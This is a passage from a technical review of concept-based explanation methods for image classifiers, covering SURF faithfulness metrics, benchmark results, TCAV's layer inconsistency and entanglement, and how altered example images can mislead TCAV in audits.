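The first objection applies at any layer, but the strength of the second depends on where the concept is deleted. ACE and MCD change pixels, so the entire network processes an unfamiliar image. When a test like CRAFT's deletes a concept at the last layer, only a linear head follows, so the logit falls by exactly the concept's contribution, however unusual the remaining activation is. SURF, the alternative that Kumar and Ahuja propose, also uses the last layer, where the second objection to deleting concepts is weakest.

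Deletion tests are more informative with a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests a model with built-in concepts, removes the concepts that contribute most to a prediction and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random concepts. The random concepts must also contribute positively. If removing the top concepts does no more damage, the ranking is no better than random selection. The control is imperfect because removing larger contributions usually changes the activation more, but it does account for the damage that any deletion would do.

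### How SURF works

SURF is short for Surrogate Faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja regard the surrogate as a stand-in for the mental arithmetic that takes a person from the explanation to the prediction, and they make three demands:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible. A complicated one moves part of the explanation into a calculation that the user never sees.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, because errors in an unused part would go unnoticed.
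- The test should measure errors for all classes, not only for the predicted or true one.

The ICE and ConceptSHAP measures fail all three. Both rebuild the activation before computing the output, do not use the importance scores, and record errors for only one class per image.

SURF multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results. If $u_{c,i}$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the explanation for class $c$, and $\alpha_{c,i}$ is its importance for that class, the predicted logit is

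$$\hat s_c = \sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\,u_{c,i} + b_c.$$

The constant $b_c$ comes from the model's final layer, and the surrogate has no parameters to train. SURF then compares the logits $s_c$ and the probabilities $P_c$ with the surrogate's over $n$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_x\sum_c \lvert s_c - \hat s_c\rvert, \qquad \mathrm{EMD} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x\sum_c \lvert P_c - \hat P_c\rvert.$$

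MAE is the mean absolute error. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of probability that must move between classes to turn one set of probabilities into the other. In this form, it equals the total variation distance from the analysis of FACE, averaged over the images.

Suppose the model's logits are 2.5 for "rabbit" and 0.5 for "hare", and the surrogate's are 1.5 and 0.5. The MAE is 0.5. The probability of "rabbit" is 88% in the model and 73% in the surrogate, so the EMD is 0.15. A surrogate that added 3 to both of the model's logits would have an MAE of 3 and an EMD of zero.

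Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each has a weakness. Logits have different scales in different networks, which makes an MAE hard to interpret by itself, and averaging over all classes dilutes an error in the predicted class. The EMD always lies between 0 and 1 but barely changes when the errors are in unlikely classes.

### Perfect and random explanations

No one knows how faithful an explanation of a real network is. To test the measures of faithfulness, Kumar and Ahuja therefore constructed three explanations whose order from most to least faithful is known. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognize the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 photographs.

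The perfect explanation has one concept per class. The concept's direction is the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, and its importance is the vector's original length. Multiplying the concept's strength by its importance gives the model's logit for that class, apart from the constant. The partly random explanation has the same directions but random importances between 0 and 1. The fully random one also has random directions. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score, the partly random one a worse score, and the fully random one the worst.

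In the 2026 version of the paper, the ConceptSHAP measure did the opposite. Its output agreed with the model's top answer for 97.6% of images with random concepts but only 9.02% with the perfect explanation. An earlier version reports all three cases, with somewhat different figures for this measure. Each cell in the table gives the agreement on the top answer, then the EMD.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
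|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100% / 0.000 | 76.7% / 0.380 | 1.2% / 0.864 |
| ICE | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 | 3.4% / 0.862 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.06% / 0.842 | 9.06% / 0.842 | 86.9% / 0.249 |

The ICE measure does not use the importance scores, so replacing them with random values does not change its result. It is still a reasonable test of the dictionary and the strengths, but a good result is not evidence that the importance scores are right.

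The high ConceptSHAP score for random concepts comes from its decoder, the small network that turns concept strengths back into an activation. The decoder has about a million parameters, and Kumar and Ahuja trained it to reproduce the model's class probabilities. Such a network can recover activations even from concept strengths along meaningless directions, as shown earlier. For example, if an arbitrary direction gives rabbits a strength of 2.4 and cars 3.2, the decoder only has to learn which activation belongs to each number.

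A decoder can usually separate 101 classes this easily from 101 random strengths together, but not from one number. The formula in the paper passes the decoder the strengths for one class at a time, but a single random number per class could hardly produce 97.6%, so the decoder presumably received them all together. The link between strengths and classes is then in the decoder's parameters, which the user never sees.

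The score of 9.02% for the perfect explanation has a different cause. The decoder probably trained poorly, perhaps because of the high initial learning rate of 0.1. If the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is likely in a layer with 2,048 channels, a decoder with a hidden layer of 500 units can reproduce the model's logits exactly from the perfect strengths. Training the decoder on absolute errors in the logits did not help, as agreement was then about 6% for both the perfect and the random explanation. A better-trained decoder might pass the first part of the check, but it would still give random concepts a high score.

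SURF was almost certain to pass this check, because the perfect explanation is the model's final layer written in the form that SURF uses. Passing confirms that SURF responds to errors in the importances and directions, but not that it is the right test for every explanation.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods: CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, MCD, HU-MCD and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used three tasks:

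- The ResNet-50 from the randomization check classifies the Caltech-101 photographs with an accuracy of 95.6%.
- A MobileNetV2 predicts attributes of the faces in CelebA and gets 91.6% of them right.
- A vision transformer estimates people's ages from photographs, with an average error of 5.1 years.

Most methods had five concepts per output. ConceptSHAP found 100 shared concepts and used the five most important for each class. The SAE had as many concepts in total as the class-specific methods (505 for Caltech-101), with five active at a time. Every class could use all of them, whereas ICE and CRAFT gave each class only its own five. MCD's five concepts were subspaces, and the benchmark gave each direction within them its own weight, so MCD could use many more weights than ICE or CRAFT. The benchmark left out MCD's residual.

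On Caltech-101, the SAE had the lowest EMD, 0.195. Even with the best method, then, about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes, on average. The paper's supplement repeats the test on two other networks:

| Method | VGG11: MAE | EMD | Same top answer | Inception-V3: MAE | EMD | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.47 | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.35 | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| MCD | 1.95 | 0.738 | 83.3% | 2.76 | 0.327 | 89.1% |
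| ICE | 3.58 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 3.34 | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| CRAFT | 2.50 | 0.844 | 51.0% | 4.26 | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.884 | 1.1% | 4.31 | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| CDISCO | 2.89 | 0.936 | 0.4% | 4.08 | 0.847 | 1.5% |

HU-MCD has no results for these two networks. The SAE has the smallest errors on both, but it is not the best at reproducing the model's top class. On VGG11, ICE agrees with the model on 93.7% of the images and the SAE on 62.4%, although ICE's average logit error is more than seven times as large. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants to know only the top class or also how the model scored the others.

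The ranking also depends on details of the benchmark. An earlier version of the paper tested five methods, not including HU-MCD or SAEs, on Caltech-101, and MCD came first with an EMD of 0.079. The lowest EMD in the 2026 version is 0.195, so MCD must have done worse there.

The earlier version also gives figures for the other two tasks. On CelebA, MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of the attributes and ICE's on 76.1%. CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and CRAFT was far below it at 19.6%. In age estimation, CDISCO's surrogate differed from the network by 32.6 years on average.

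Several methods could not run on the age task. ICE and CRAFT cannot handle a transformer's negative activations, and HU-MCD's masking needs convolutional layers. The researchers also found MCD incompatible with vision transformers. ConceptSHAP could not be used because it divides up classification accuracy, which does not apply to estimating an age.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Concepts fitted to one class describe images of other classes badly, and only ICE and MCD have importance scores that add up to the logit. The second reason also helps explain why adding concepts often failed to improve the results. Each extra concept adds a term to the surrogate's sum, and if its importance score is not the right weight, that term can increase the error.

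### Importance scores as weights

SURF treats every importance score as the increase in the logit when the concept's strength rises by 1. This does not fit scores such as CRAFT's Sobol indices, which are unsigned shares of variance, or ConceptSHAP's scores, which are shares of accuracy. Neither is in units of logits, so multiplying them by a concept strength gives no meaningful quantity.

In the earlier head, "ears" has a weight of 2, "grass" has a weight of −1 and the bias is 0.5. For an image with an ears strength of 1.5 and a grass strength of 1, the logit is 2.5, and the Sobol indices are 0.9 for ears and 0.1 for grass. SURF would use these indices as weights and predict 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.95. For an image with no ears and a grass strength of 2, the true logit is −1.5. With the same indices, SURF would predict 0.7, because the positive index for grass makes it count as evidence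 for "rabbit".

If the dictionary rebuilds both activations exactly, the reconstruction error is zero and the head still outputs 2.5 and −1.5. This perfect score shows that the dictionary and the strengths retain what the head needs. The same explanation scores poorly on SURF, which tests whether a user could calculate the model's output from the strengths and importances in the explanation.

A poor SURF score can thus come from a bad dictionary or from importances that were not designed to be used as weights. To separate the two, an analyst could keep CRAFT's dictionary and replace each Sobol index with the dot product of the class weights and the concept direction. Any remaining error would come from the dictionary and the concept strengths.

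ICE already uses such weights, so SURF uses its importance scores correctly. ICE's EMD was still 0.616 on VGG11 and 0.595 on Inception-V3. Incorrect use of importance scores therefore cannot explain all the poor results. The large logit errors that Kůr and colleagues found in their reconstructions did not involve importance scores.

SURF has other limits. The benchmark covers only the final linear layer, so it does not test concepts from earlier layers, such as CRAFT's sub-concepts. A perfect score also does not show that the concepts are meaningful. For example, the perfect explanation in the randomization check explains "rabbit" by a single direction that represents "rabbit". Kumar and Ahuja leave interpretability to studies with people. Their critique appears to have no published reply so far.

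SURF also does not test which parts of the image the concept strengths depend on. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests this in medical images. It changes groups of neighbouring pixels, records how the confidence in each concept shifts, and fits a surrogate made of decision trees to predict the shifts. The surrogate was generally more accurate for concepts from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, than for those from a model that processes images and text. An accurate surrogate shows that a concept responds predictably to changes in the image, which is necessary for locating the concept but does not show that the classifier uses it.

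### Different answers at different layers

A concept direction can be misleading even when the score calculated from it is correct. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, study three ways in which this happens with TCAV. They first ask whether directions for the same concept in two layers can mean the same thing. Let $t$ be the part of the network between the layers. Directions $v$ and $v'$ are consistent if, for every activation $a$,

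$$t(a + v) = t(a) + v'.$$

A step along $v$ in the first layer then always has the same effect as a step along $v'$ in the second. The researchers prove that this requires $t$ to be a linear function plus a constant and possibly a part that repeats exactly with every step of $v$. Ordinary layers are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if a ReLU separates the two layers, adding 1 to a channel raises its output by 1 when the channel's value is 2 but changes nothing when it is −2, so no single $v'$ fits both cases.

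They tested this on directions for "striped" in a ResNet-50. An error remained even when they adjusted the second direction to match the first as closely as possible. The original directions still matched better than random ones, so the two layers encode something related.

TCAV can therefore give different answers at different layers. In the ResNet-50, linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. The TCAV scores at one late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while those at earlier layers suggested no effect. To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers calculated the share $q$ of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random directions, and defined agreement as $|2q - 1|$. Agreement is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of that average, 0.5 if three out of four are, and 0 if they are evenly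 split.

The average agreement was 0.87 for 6 classes and 16 concepts on ImageNet. About 2% of the combinations were evenly split, and 14% scored 0.5 or less. Most conclusions would therefore hold at another layer, but testing only one layer cannot show which ones. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several. Conflicting scores may both be correct, since the layers may represent different aspects of the concept.

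### Entangled concepts and fixed locations

The second problem is entanglement, where one direction represents several concepts. Nicolson and colleagues studied it with Elements, a dataset of artificial images of shapes with different colours and textures, which let them control how often these properties occurred together. In one version, colour and shape were independent. In a second, only triangles could be red, and in a third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became more alike with each version and were almost the same in the third.

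In the second version, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although only texture and shape define that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, and the researchers conclude that it probably did not use colour. This accuracy shows that the network does not need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle, because no other shape was red. Testing it on striped red squares would help show whether it does. The TCAV score alone does not show whether the network uses colour or the two directions merely overlap.

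Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the direction for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so a step towards "red" is also a step away from the other two. Comparing the directions for related concepts can reveal both kinds of entanglement before anyone interprets the scores.

The third problem is that a direction may represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general, just as the earlier probe detected ears at only one position. For a layer with a spatial grid, an analyst can split the direction into one vector per position and plot the vectors' lengths. Very uneven lengths show that the direction depends on location.

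For the class "striped triangles on the left", a direction trained on stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while one trained on stripes on the right often did no better than random directions. This difference was useful because it correctly showed that the network responds to stripes differently depending on where they are.

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for concept directions that dermatologists would recognize. With random images as negative examples, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. For irrelevant features such as rulers and dark corners, it was 80% to 90%. The directions a doctor would most want to use are therefore the least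 reliable. The negative examples also affect what a direction means, because the direction separates the concept from whatever those images contain.

### Choice and manipulation of the example images

The source of the images matters even when they all show the intended concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports that learning the concepts from different sets of images led to very different explanations, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If a network can recognize a bird species more reliably than anyone can detect "hooked beak" in its activations, it is doubtful that the beak explains the prediction. The paper recommends using only concepts that are easy to learn, and its studies with people suggest that an explanation should show no more than 32 concepts.

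Someone can also alter the example images deliberately. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) changed these images slightly so that the network's activations for them resembled its activations for something else. They left the network and the photographs under study unchanged. TCAV then no longer identified stripes as important for "zebra". With another set of altered images, its results suggested that corgis were important for recognizing honeycombs.

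The strength of the effect varied with the class, the concept and the layer. Images altered for one network also distorted TCAV's results on other networks, including a vision transformer. The same changes disrupted a second technique, which generates pictures to show what a unit responds to, because it learns directions from example images, as TCAV does.

Automatic extraction does not need labelled examples of each concept, so this attack does not apply to it directly. But in the earlier version of their paper, Kumar and Ahuja tested a related case by altering 100 photographs to change the classifier's predictions, without changing the explanation methods. The MAE rose significantly for all five methods, by 0.34 to 0.73, so the explanations were less accurate on images that misled the network.

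The attack on TCAV matters most in an audit, where an outside party may supply the example images. An auditor can repeat the analysis with images from another source, but a different explanation does not prove tampering, because explanations can also differ between image collections that nobody has tampered with.
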